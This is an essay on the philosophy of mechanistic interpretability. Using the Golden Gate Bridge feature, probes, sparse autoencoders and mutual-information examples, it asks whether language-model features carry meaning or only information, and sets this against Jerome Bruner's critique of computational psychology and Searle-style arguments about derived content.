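# Do a language model's internal features carry meaning or only information? Bruner's distinction applied to interpretability

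## What a feature is, and how information differs from meaning

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, involves finding a pattern inside the model and giving it a label such as "deception", "sarcasm" or "errors in code". Researchers then often say that the pattern represents what the label names. "Represents" can be taken in a strong or a weak sense, and doubt about its use is older than these models. In 1990, the psychologist Jerome Bruner made the same criticism of his own discipline, which he said had exchanged meaning for information.

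In the best-known claim of this kind, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) argued that one unit inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then the medium-sized model of the AI company Anthropic, represents the Golden Gate Bridge. The unit is most active on references to the bridge, whether in English, Chinese, Korean, Russian or Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers derived it from text alone. When they set the unit to ten times its highest normal value, the model started to identify itself as the bridge.

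To support the claim that a feature represents a concept, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. Someone who hears that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge will usually also conclude that the feature is about the bridge, in roughly the way a postcard of it is. The difference matters when the feature fires on something else. At low strength it also responds to other San Francisco landmarks, and a critical commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that most of its firings have nothing to do with the bridge. Those firings are mistakes, or at best hesitant guesses, only if the feature is about the bridge, because a feature that merely varies with certain texts has nothing to be mistaken about.

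### Activations, features and the tools for finding them

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result to them. The numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations. They have no labels, because the model's developers didn't decide what each number would stand for.

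Researchers first hoped to interpret these numbers one at a time, but a single position in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most work now looks for directions instead. A direction is another list of the same length. If the lists had three numbers rather than thousands, the activation for some token might be (2, 0, 1) and a direction might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. This sum measures how far the activation points along that direction, and researchers treat it as the strength of a feature at that token. They say that the feature fires when its strength is clearly above zero.

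A feature is a pattern inside a model, usually a direction in its activations, that researchers treat as one unit and label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour), which share only the property of being internal units on which one can intervene. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature for some concept more strictly, as a geometric structure whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. They say "geometric structure" because straight directions are only a useful approximation. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces, and a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only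 place where the model encodes it. The definition requires prediction and causal relevance, but not that the feature be capable of getting the concept wrong.

Researchers find and test features mainly with three tools. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property off a model's activations. They might collect thousands of passages, half of them about dogs, record the activations on each, and adjust the probe until it sorts the dog passages from the rest. If it also sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text concerns dogs. But a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to sort almost anything, so Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task with random labels. Only the probe's margin over the control counts as evidence about the activations. Even a good margin doesn't show that the model uses the information. *A Philosophical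 Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Researchers must choose what a probe looks for, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without making that choice. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few units from a large list that the network learns during training. The training penalises poor reconstruction of the original activation and the use of many units at once. In the largest of the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues built, the list had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sum recovered at least 65% of the variation in the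 activations, so the decomposition is approximate. Roughly 65% of the units did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. The procedure numbers the units but does not name them. People named number 31,164,353 the Golden Gate Bridge feature only after looking at the passages on which it fired.

The third tool is intervention, in which researchers change an activation and observe the effect on the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or hold a feature at a chosen strength, as with the bridge. In patching, they transplant activations from one run of the model into another. Millière and Buckner describe the standard case. The model completes a sentence about the capital of France, and the researchers save its activations. It then completes the same sentence about Germany with "Berlin". The researchers run the sentence about Germany again, but replace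 one component's activations with those saved from the sentence about France. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to answer, which is more than a probe could establish.

### What a bit measures

"Information" has a precise sense in all this, and a thin one. One thing carries information about another when the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the first narrows down the second. Mutual information states by how much, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For a topic D and a feature F,

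I(D; F) = H(D) − H(D | F),

where H(D) is the uncertainty about the topic beforehand and H(D | F) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows whether the feature fired.

Take a hundred passages, fifty of them about dogs, and a feature that fires on 90% of the dog passages and 10% of the others. It fires on 45 passages about dogs and on 5 about something else. Before anyone looks at the feature, the uncertainty about the topic is exactly 1 bit. Among the fifty passages where the feature fires, nine in ten concern dogs; among the fifty where it stays quiet, one in ten does. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both groups:

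−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

The feature therefore carries 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits about whether a passage concerns dogs.

If the pattern is reversed, so that the feature fires on 10% of the dog passages and 90% of the others, an observer who sees it fire should bet against dogs at nine to one instead of on them at the same odds. The remaining uncertainty is still 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is still 0.53 bits. A probe would adjust to the reversal by flipping the sign of one weight. Yet if the feature meant "dog" in both cases, it would be mostly right in the first and mostly wrong in the second, a difference that mutual information does not measure.

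The original feature fires on five passages without dogs, but the probabilities show only that such firings are rare. After the reversal, the rare firings are the ones on dog passages. We can call either group mistakes only if we have already decided what firing means, and counting can't settle that. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the topic carries 0.53 bits about the feature, just as the feature does about the topic. Aboutness is not symmetrical, since a sentence can be about a dog without the dog being about the sentence.

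### Being about something, and being wrong about it

Meaning, or semantic content, is what a state is about or what it represents as true, so a state with meaning can be correct or mistaken. A note that reads "the dog is in the garden" is about a particular dog, and it is correct if she is there and wrong if she isn't. Being wrong about something is misrepresentation, and a state that only correlates with something cannot misrepresent it. A fast pulse correlates with excitement and so carries information about it. If coffee has quickened the pulse, a doctor who infers excitement makes a mistake, but the pulse has not misrepresented anything.

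The content of the note also differs from its vehicle, the physical state that carries it. The vehicle is the ink, which has a colour and a chemistry that the dog lacks. In a language model, the vehicle would be a numerical state, such as a direction in the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" sometimes for the direction and sometimes for the curve, bridge or positive sentiment in the input. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the bridge result, uses it both ways. It describes features as "concepts that activate" when the model reads relevant text, and a few lines later identifies one of them with a specific combination of neurons. Neurons activate, but it is at best unclear whether concepts can. A reader who moves from the first description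 to the second assumes, without an argument, that the neurons have content.

Separating vehicles from content splits one research question into two. The first is which states inside a model serve as vehicles. Researchers can answer it by dissecting the model, and the tools above are well suited to that. The second is what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues assign this question to a theory of content, and philosophers have proposed several such theories.

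Recent work often explicitly claims that features carry meaning. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. To check that these directions "represent semantic content rather than merely low-level features of the prompt", they wrote a message from a user who has taken Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The strength of the emotion directions changed with the dose, although the wording hardly changed. Steering the model along the "blissful" direction also raised its stated preference for the activities they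 steered on, while steering along "hostile" lowered it.

This experiment rules out the least interesting explanation, that the directions respond to particular words. But "semantic content" has a weaker sense here than it has for the note on the table. The Tylenol test shows that the directions carry information about what the message implies, beyond its wording. If one of them rose on a harmless dose, we couldn't determine from the test whether that was a false alarm about the user's safety, a correct forecast of an anxious reply, or no kind of judgement at all.

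According to Millière and Buckner, who draw on the philosophical literature, an activation pattern must meet three conditions to count as representing something. It must carry information about the thing, influence the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Probes give evidence about the first condition and interventions about the second, but interpretability has no standard test for the third.

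### Carrying information, being usable, being used

Some of the disagreement over "represents" comes from people using the word to mean different things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), written by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the existing uses into three levels. It does not rank the levels. Each suits some research and leaves out something that another covers.

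At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Heart rate represents excitement, and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input. Machine learning researchers commonly use the word this way, which lets them study the mathematical properties of activations without first deciding what counts as a representation. But Level 1 can't account for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image reaching her eyes. She reaches to the left for an object on her right, and we want to say that her visual system has misrepresented where it is. Yet her visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone's, just as the reversed dog feature carries as much as the original. Level 1 also doesn't settle which one thing a state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond where a bright patch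 meets a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, so at Level 1 it plausibly represents all three. Because dependence runs both ways, effects represent their causes and causes represent their effects. Imagined scenes are also a problem for Level 1, since it is hard to say which actual state of the world they depend on.

Level 2 also requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could exploit, and often both. The signals leaving the retina contain all the information that later stages of vision will have about which object is in view, because processing can preserve or lose information but cannot create it. In the retina, however, that information is so tangled that no simple readout could extract it. Later stages put it into a form from which a weighted sum can extract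 it, which counts as a gain at Level 2. A linear probe is a typical Level 2 instrument because it tests for a particular property in a particular, easily read format.

Level 2 takes the system's goals into account, so a representation can again be wrong. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose that a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. By Level 1, it represents faces-or-outlets and is never wrong, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. By Level 2, if the area's task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. But this judgment depends on a scientist's view of what the task is and what the rest of the system can decode, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disputes about either. A state may also count as a representation under Level 2 when nothing downstream uses it.

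Level 3 counts only states that the system actually uses, meaning states that help cause what happens next. For language models, Baker and colleagues write that calling an internal state a genuine semantic representation at this level requires showing that interventions on it predictably affect the output. Errors can now be located in particular episodes. When a hand closes on empty air, the error is traced to the internal state that had the effect a real object would have had. The prism glasses case counts as misuse, because good information about the object feeds into the wrong movement. However, Level 3 excludes states that matter only for later learning, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but does not yet understand. Isolating causes is also hard, especially in brains. And even a well-established causal role may not settle what a state represents. Scientists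 have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether the state there represents frog food or small moving things.

Calling a state usable or used, as at Levels 2 and 3, also presupposes a user, a person or system that uses the state for some task. The user need not be the system under study. Baker and colleagues mention patterns of brain activity that a security system could use to identify a person, whatever those patterns mean to the brain that produces them. Probes raise a similar worry. The user of a probe is mainly the researcher who trained it, so its success may reflect what she can do with the activations more than what the model does with them.

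At a neuroscience conference in 2024, the group asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representations and at which level they publish. Some said they think at a higher level than they publish at, and none said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the result fits the interpretability literature, where researchers tend to give features labels that go beyond what their tests have shown.

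The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on all three levels. It carries information about the text in an easily read format, and changing its strength changes what the model writes. The state in the frog's brain does roughly as well, and people still argue over its content. It is an open question whether success at labelling features, predicting behaviour from them and changing behaviour through them gives any reason to think that features are about something and could be wrong about it. This success may show only that features vary with what is in the text and affect the output.

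## Bruner's argument that psychology exchanged meaning for information

Bruner helped found cognitive psychology, but in *Acts of Meaning* (1990) he argued that the field had set out to study meaning and had drifted into studying information processing. He ranked cognitive science among the "leading growth shares on the academic bourse", and suspected that technical success had drawn it away from its original question. Interpretability has had technical successes too. Whether his argument applies to them depends on which of his claims is meant, because he made several without separating them.

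### What the cognitive revolution was for

Before the 1950s, behaviourists dominated American psychology. They held that psychologists should study only measurable stimuli and responses and avoid talk of hidden mental entities such as ideas. Bruner and his friends wanted to replace behaviourism rather than improve it by adding some talk about the mind. He describes their project as "an all-out effort to establish meaning as the central concept of psychology". Psychologists would describe the meanings people create from their encounters with the world, then propose hypotheses about how people create them.

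The project needed allies outside psychology. Bruner and the psychologist George Miller set up a Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard, with a philosopher, a historian and a linguist on its advisory committee. Bruner recalls in *Actos de significado* (1991), the Spanish edition of *Acts of Meaning*, that Paul Freund of the law faculty sometimes came to the colloquia. Freund thought the Center was studying how rules like those of grammar, rather than laws of nature, affect human action, which he considered the subject of jurisprudence too.

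Howard Gardner, a psychologist who had written a history of the cognitive revolution, read a draft of Bruner's book and found its account of the decade hard to recognise. In *Green Ideas Sleeping Furiously*, Gardner (1995) objects that a leaning towards meaning was hardly typical of the other founders, and that Bruner kept his own humanistic interests separate from his research. If psychology did exchange meaning for information, Bruner was among the first to do so. *A Study of Thinking*, the 1956 book with which he helped start the revolution, examined how people sort objects into categories. Gardner writes that the work largely ignored meaning and culture, and that a computer could readily have simulated it. Boden, in *Information and Cognitive Science*, adds that the study distinguished positive from negative information and examined how performance declines under information overload.

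Boden also disputes Bruner's account of what psychology got in exchange for meaning. Claude Shannon, the engineer who gave "information" its technical sense in 1948, insisted that information in this sense did not imply meaning. Most cognitive scientists wanted "semantic" computation, which would work with words, concepts and propositions, so they soon abandoned Shannon's theory. They continued to use the word "information", but in its everyday sense, in which information is always about something. Bruner is therefore wrong if he means that his colleagues stopped caring about meaning. But Boden reports that they assumed their programs could represent meanings, and philosophers such as John Searle argued that this assumption was false. Scientists can want to study meaning and still build a theory that leaves it out. We need Bruner's argument about computation, which does not depend on his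 memory of the 1950s, to judge whether cognitive scientists did this.

### From computability to a system that is blind to sonnets

Bruner traces the change to a new standard for theories. Psychologists adopted computation as their "ruling metaphor" and computability as "a necessary criterion of a good theoretical model". This standard requires a psychologist with a theory of memory to state it precisely enough for a computer to run it, which favours some questions over others. Bruner's example of a question that suits the standard is how best to give an operator control information to keep a vehicle in a set orbit. The standard shuts out the question of how the idea of the self in Homeric Greece differs from the one in the post-industrial world.

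Bruner then argues that before a computer can start, its inputs must be in a code, and someone must have decided what the items in the code stand for. "Meaning is preassigned to messages," he writes. It does not result from the computation, and it has no relevance to the computation "save in the arbitrary sense of assignment". Suppose a clinic records 1 for each patient with a fever and 0 for each patient without one, and a program counts the ones. The total is the number of patients with a fever. If the staff had used 1 for patients with insurance, the total would have been the number of insured patients, but the program would have gone through the same steps, because the staff's convention is not part of the program.

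The machine Bruner describes stores messages at addresses in memory and fetches them on instructions from a central control unit. It may hold them in a temporary store, and it lists, orders, combines or compares them. It is "blind" to whether it is storing "words from Shakespeare's sonnets or numbers from a random number table". Information theory does not remove this blindness. Its measures, such as mutual information, count a message as informative if it narrows down a set of alternatives, and someone has to fix those alternatives first.

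Bruner allows that some operations come close to meaning. A program can look up a word's dictionary entry at its address. It can also solve an anagram by rearranging the letters and checking each result against a list, getting from "listen" to "silent" without understanding either word. But he concludes that a system confined to precise, arbitrary entries and strict rules for relating them cannot handle vagueness, words with several senses, metaphor or connotation. When such a system seems to handle them, he compares it to a monkey in the British Museum that finds the answer by brute force or a risky rule of thumb.

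Up to the sonnets, Bruner explains where the meaning of a message comes from, but by the end he is predicting what machines will be unable to do. To make this move, he has to assume that anyone who assigns meanings beforehand must also fix a list of precise categories beforehand. The clinic's staff did both, but it is not obvious that the first always requires the second.

### Four claims and how they depend on each other

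Bruner argues that people give messages their meaning before any computation takes place, and that this meaning plays no part in the computing (the assignment claim). He predicts that information processing cannot cope with vagueness, multiple senses or metaphor (the capability claim). The rest of the book adds that people make meaning in a culture and largely through narrative (the culture claim), and that interpretation is a better aim for psychology than causal explanation (the interpretation claim).

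Bruner illustrates the culture claim with a family he calls the Goodhertzes, made up of a Brooklyn heating contractor, his wife and their four grown children. Gardner recounts that Bruner and his associates recorded each member's life story and observed the family together over a year. All six unknowingly distinguished home, which was safe and slightly boring, from "the real world", which was dangerous and exciting. The meaning of "home" to them depends on that contrast and on the family's stories about moving between the two, none of which a dictionary entry would contain.

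Bruner distinguished the narrative mode of thought, which deals with human intentions and their consequences, from a logical or scientific mode, which aims at formal description. But he did not keep the two strictly apart. *Bruner and Hybridity* (2000), a talk by the psychologist Michael Cole, collects passages in which Bruner describes scientists as telling stories on the way to testable hypotheses. Cole also notes that Bruner adopted the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's view that there is "no such thing as a human nature independent of culture".

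Some readers thought Bruner had not gone far enough. In *Culture Is Not an Environment of the Mind*, a review of a later book, McDermott (1999) argues that Bruner's phrase "culture as in the mind" still starts from an individual mind and treats culture as an influence on it, whereas mind and culture exist only in what people do with one another. If McDermott is right, a researcher who searches for meaning inside a single head is looking in the wrong place, and so, presumably, is one who searches inside a single network.

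Bruner states the interpretation claim mostly through rhetorical questions. In the preface to *Acts of Meaning*, he asks whether plausible interpretations are not "preferable to causal explanations", particularly when researchers can get a causal explanation only by making what they study so artificial that it hardly resembles human life. To insist on causes, he writes, "simply bars us from trying to understand how human beings interpret their worlds". McGinn (1991), in *Imagining an orgasm*, a philosopher's review of Bruner's book and two others, leaves the matter more open. He welcomed what he saw as psychology's return to meaning after a long ban, whereas Bruner thought psychology was drifting away from it. McGinn thought this return raised the question of whether a theory that makes serious use of meaning can have laws, causes and mechanisms, as a theory of gravity does, and that psychologists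 could no longer leave that question to philosophers. In preferring interpretation, Bruner assumes that the answer is no, or at least that the causal theory would not be worth having.

The culture claim supports the interpretation claim. If meanings exist only in a community's shared practices of interpretation, then anyone who wants to know what an act means has to interpret it too. But one can accept the culture claim and still look for causes, for instance by asking how children learn their community's stories. The culture claim also supports the assignment claim if computers are outside culture, because any meaning in their messages must then come from the people inside it. The assignment claim doesn't depend on this support, however, because someone who thought that meaning came from natural selection, and had no interest in narrative, could accept the assignment claim just as easily.

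The capability claim is separate from the other three, and it is the only one that a performance test could refute. It does not follow from the assignment claim, because a machine might handle ambiguous words very well through steps in which their meaning plays no part. It does not imply the assignment claim either, because a creature could have thoughts of its own and still be very bad at metaphor.

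### The word "cloud" and the missing list of contexts

Six years later, in *The Culture of Education*, Bruner (1996) recast the dispute as one between two views of the mind. Computationalists see the mind as a device for managing "finite, coded, unambiguous information about the world". Culturalists hold that human minds exist only through the use of a culture's symbols and tools. Bruner's tone is milder than in 1990. He calls the supposed contradiction between the two views a misunderstanding and accepts a role for both. Once people have established a meaning, they can formalise it for a computer to manage, although this loses the subtleties of context and metaphor. People also often have to interpret what a computer produces, as statisticians do when they work out what a group of correlated variables from a factor analysis represents.

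The book also argues for the capability claim, which the 1990 passage made without argument. Suppose a computer receives the word "cloud", which may refer to the weather, a state of mind or something else. A dictionary can list the senses, but to choose among them the computer would need some way of coding the contexts in which the word occurs. Bruner supposes that this would take a second list, a "contexticon", with an entry for every possible context. Unlike words, contexts are infinite in number, so nobody could complete the list. In *Hamlet*, the prince teases Polonius about a cloud shaped like a camel. On Bruner's reading, he hopes the banter will draw out guilt and some knowledge of his father's death. Bruner doubts that even the best contexticon imaginable would cover this use of "cloud".

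Bruner argues that human readers guess at the meaning of a whole text from its parts, then revise their reading of the parts in light of the whole. In his view, computationalists who try to capture this circular process "have not even come near to succeeding", and many people believe they probably never will. But he now concedes that no known procedure could settle whether computation can ever capture it, which is much weaker than his 1990 claim.

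Language models descend from connectionist networks, also called parallel distributed processing (PDP) models. These consist of many simple units that work at the same time, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Bruner dismisses many PDP models as veiled versions of association theory, which he says gained little as it passed from Aristotle to Locke to Pavlov to the behaviourist Clark Hull. He names James McClelland, a leading figure in PDP research, among those trying to prove that computation can handle even the messiness of meaning. He also remarks that people must interpret the output of parallel processing, just as they must interpret a factor analysis.

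None of these comments addresses the fact that connectionist networks form categories during training, which is the property that causes the most trouble for his argument. Bruner requires the rules of a computation to be unambiguous and specifiable in advance. A neural network's arithmetic and training procedure both meet that requirement. But he also takes the categories to be fixed in advance, which he calls the most severe limit on computational models of the mind. The developers of a language model choose its vocabulary of tokens, but they do not give it a list of word senses or contexts. Any distinctions it draws between senses or between contexts form during training.

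### How language models handle multiple senses and metaphor

The contexticon argument fails because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases without listing them. Anyone who knows how to add can find the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before. A language model handles context in much the same way. It starts with the same list of numbers for every occurrence of "cloud", then adjusts those numbers by adding others computed from the preceding words.

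A toy version needs only two numbers, the first for weather and the second for states of mind. Let "cloud" start at (1, 1), "rain" at (2, 0) and "judgement" at (0, 2), and let the model add 0.8 times the earlier word to "cloud". In "a rain cloud" and "her judgement was under a cloud", the results are

(1, 1) + 0.8 × (2, 0) = (2.6, 1)

(1, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1, 2.6).

The same rule moves "cloud" towards the weather in one phrase and towards the mind in the other, and it would give a result for any earlier word. In a real model, the 0.8 is computed from the text, and the model makes a new adjustment in every layer.

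The rule always gives an answer, but the answer need not be right, and early language models often got it wrong. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could tell if a word had the same sense in two sentences. Given a few examples, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. People score about 80% on this test. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did as well as systems built specially to identify word senses. When models were asked to explain freely what a word meant in its sentence, accuracy reached 98%. The tasks differ, so the 49.4% and 98% can't be compared directly. Still, a system that explains almost every word correctly in context can handle multiple senses by any ordinary standard.

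The evidence on metaphor is more mixed. Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2024), in *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, tested GPT-4 on metaphors from Serbian poetry in English translation, chosen because the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. Judges who did not know that an AI was involved rated its interpretations above those of college students. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested models on several collections of inference and question-answering tasks and found that performance depended more on sentence length and overlap in wording than on metaphorical content. A good score on a metaphor test may therefore have little to do with skill at metaphor. But this finding does not support Bruner's view that metaphor would stop an information-processing system altogether, since metaphor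 affected performance less than sentence length did.

As a general statement about information processing, the capability claim is false for words with several senses and very probably false for metaphor. None of these studies tested vagueness. Miłkowski, who defends the view that the brain literally computes, finds in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey* that many objections to this view follow the same pattern: people can do a certain thing, computers never will, so the mind is not a computer. Critics once made this argument about winning at chess. He argues that the "never" is difficult to take seriously without a formal proof, and the closest Bruner came to one was the contexticon.

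A defender of Bruner could return to the monkey in the British Museum and object that models succeed by brute force, having trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a brute-force program tries candidate answers and checks them against a criterion, as with the anagram. A model interpreting an unfamiliar line of poetry has no list of candidates and no answer to check them against. The defender could also insist that coping with metaphor requires understanding it, and that models only appear to understand. That may be true, but then no test result could count against the claim about capability, which has become a claim about where meaning comes from.

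### What computation leaves open

High scores on these tests do not refute the assignment claim. People wrote the sentences and decided which explanations were correct, and in between the model computed with numbers. It receives each token as an identification number, and the choice of number is arbitrary in the sense Bruner meant. If the developers shuffled the numbers before training, so that "cloud" took the number that had belonged to "weasel" and so on through the vocabulary, the model would do equally well as long as they kept to the new numbering. The table that links numbers to words would have changed, but the model never uses the table's meaning.

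Bruner's remark about sonnets needs qualifying. No amount of training would let a model predict the next digit in a table of random digits more than one time in ten, but a model trained on poetry soon learns to predict words far better than chance. A language model is therefore sensitive to the difference between sonnets and random numbers, and is at most blind to what the sonnets are about. The word "preassigned" fits a model's tokens, whose meanings speakers of the language settled long before training, but not its activations, which start out without labels. If people are the source of the activations' meaning, they supply it afterwards, when they label features.

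How much of the assignment claim still holds depends on what "computation" and "information" mean, and Bruner uses the two almost interchangeably. Piccinini and Scarantino argue in *Computation vs. Information Processing* that this common habit has caused much confusion. Psychology took the idea of computation from the mathematical logic of the 1930s, above all from Alan Turing, and the idea of information from the engineering of control and communication in the 1940s. They define digital computation as the processing of strings of digits according to general rules. A digit is any state that the system can reliably distinguish from its other states. It need not stand for anything, so a computer can process "2#r %h@" as readily as "avocado". Standard networks trained by backpropagation, the method developers also use to train language models, compute in this sense.

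Piccinini and Scarantino distinguish three kinds of information. Shannon information depends only on how improbable a message is. If one outcome has a probability of 0.9999 and the other 0.0001, the first carries −log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001 bits and the second −log₂ 0.0001 ≈ 13.3 bits, whatever they mean. Natural information rests on a physical connection, as when smoke carries information about fire. Unlike natural information, non-natural information can be false. For example, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the driver has miscounted and there are still seats.

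The sentence "I have a toothache" can carry three kinds of information. It carries Shannon information if its letters come from a process with certain probabilities, and natural information if people reliably say it only when they have a toothache. It carries non-natural information because of what the words mean in English, even when the speaker is lying.

Bruner's sentence "Information is indifferent with respect to meaning" is true of Shannon information but false of non-natural information, which Piccinini and Scarantino treat as much the same thing as representation, and which most of Boden's cognitive scientists were looking for. His view of computation holds up better. The definition of computation doesn't require the digits to mean anything, so computing alone doesn't produce meaning. But it doesn't follow that any meaning a computing system's states have must have been assigned by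 someone. Piccinini and Scarantino describe the computer in a car, whose digits carry natural information about the state of the car. This connection between the digits and the car explains why the computer successfully regulates fuel injection and ignition timing, and it would hold even if nobody read the digits. Piccinini and Scarantino leave open whether natural information, perhaps with something added, can give rise to non-natural information, which can be false.

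Defenders of computationalism can accept all of this. Miłkowski writes that computers "need no semantics to be computers", so the brain might be a computer even if Searle is right that running a program never produces meaning. Meaning may require something besides computation, and most theorists who have tried to identify it appeal to a state's function or to the information the state carries about its surroundings. The assignment claim is true of computation considered by itself, but brains and language models also have histories, and their states affect what they do. The claim therefore cannot settle whether any of those states are about something.

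## The view that features carry only information and people supply the meaning

Bruner's assignment claim concerns messages that people have coded before a computation starts. Nobody codes a language model's features in advance, so the claim as he stated it doesn't cover them. But people label features afterwards, and one can argue that these labels give features the only meaning they have. On this view, the Golden Gate Bridge feature carries information about certain texts and pictures, and anything more that its name suggests comes from the researchers who named it.

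### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A language model computes over numbers.
2. The arithmetic is the same whatever anyone takes the numbers to stand for.
3. The labels on features come from researchers, or from other language models that researchers use to write labels.
4. Nothing else about the model, its history or its surroundings gives its features content.

Any content a feature has is therefore derived, meaning that the feature has it only because someone outside the model interprets the feature that way. This argument extends Bruner's claim to meanings that people assign after the computation, and Bruner did not make it himself.

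Two imaginary households illustrate premise 2. The first has a dog called Rex and a cat called Tom, and its members often write "Rex barks" and "Tom purrs". The second has a cat called Rex and a dog called Tom, and its members use "barks" to mean purring and "purrs" to mean barking. They write the same two sentences, which are true of their pets too. A model trained on either household's notes would receive the same strings and, from the same starting point, learn the same numbers, so its arithmetic could not determine whether "Rex" stands for a dog or a cat.

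Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argues that any formal system has many possible interpretations. Even the axioms of elementary arithmetic fit structures other than the numbers that mathematicians had in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, apply this point to a whole language. They imagine English\*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and argue that a model trained on it would plausibly learn exactly the same weights as one trained on English, provided that the statistics of the text stayed the same. For that to happen, the meanings have to change together. If "bat" alone changed its meaning to "teapot", people would stop writing that bats hang upside down in caves.

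Premise 3 describes how interpretability researchers work. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes designating an internal property from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a property, measure its activation and intervene on it with systematic effects while knowing it only by an identifier or a set of coordinates. Deciding which human concept it matches is a further step, and researchers can get it wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automated labels did not fit what the features did. However, bad labels don't favour the derived view over its rivals, since people can also mistranslate a sentence that has a meaning of its own.

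The first three premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them without the fourth. Brain cells also follow the same chemistry whatever anyone takes their activity to stand for, and neuroscientists label them too. If the first three premises were enough, human thoughts would also have only derived content, and that content would have no source. Anyone who uses the argument against features therefore has to explain what people have that features lack.

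Derived content can still be wrong. A fuel gauge is about fuel only because its makers and users treat it that way, but it is wrong if it points to "full" when the tank is empty. The driver can't correct it by deciding that "full" now means "empty", because the makers have settled what the gauge is for. Feature labels are less stable. When the bridge feature fires weakly on another San Francisco landmark, it is wrong under its present label. Relabelling it "San Francisco landmarks" would remove the error without any change to the model, so on the derived view the mistake was the researchers'.

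### Searle, Harnad and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think his replies come from a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the symbols. In Schweizer's restatement of the argument, the mind has content of its own and no manipulation of symbols by rule can capture that content, so the mind is more than a system that manipulates symbols by rule.

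Searle believed that computers differ from people in lacking consciousness, which he took to be a product of the physical workings of the brain. In his view, words and machines both get their content from conscious minds. He explained that we naturally talk as if machines had thoughts because "our tools are extensions of our purposes" (quoted in Stone and Stojnić, 2026, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*).

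He later argued that computation is relative to an observer. Physics describes voltages, and someone has to decide which count as 1 and which as 0 before there is a program. He suggested that, on a loose enough scheme, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's steps. If so, people supply even the computation that premise 1 assumes. But the argument applies poorly to features. Nobody can edit a document by pushing on the wall, whereas holding the bridge feature at a high value changes what the model writes. That effect doesn't depend on an observer, even if the choice of which voltages to call 1 does.

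Schweizer accepts that symbol manipulation can't produce content but denies that consciousness can either. In his view, our thoughts only seem, when we introspect, to have a special connection to their objects. This removes the contrast between people and machines. It also undermines the derived view, because people can't give features content that their own thoughts lack.

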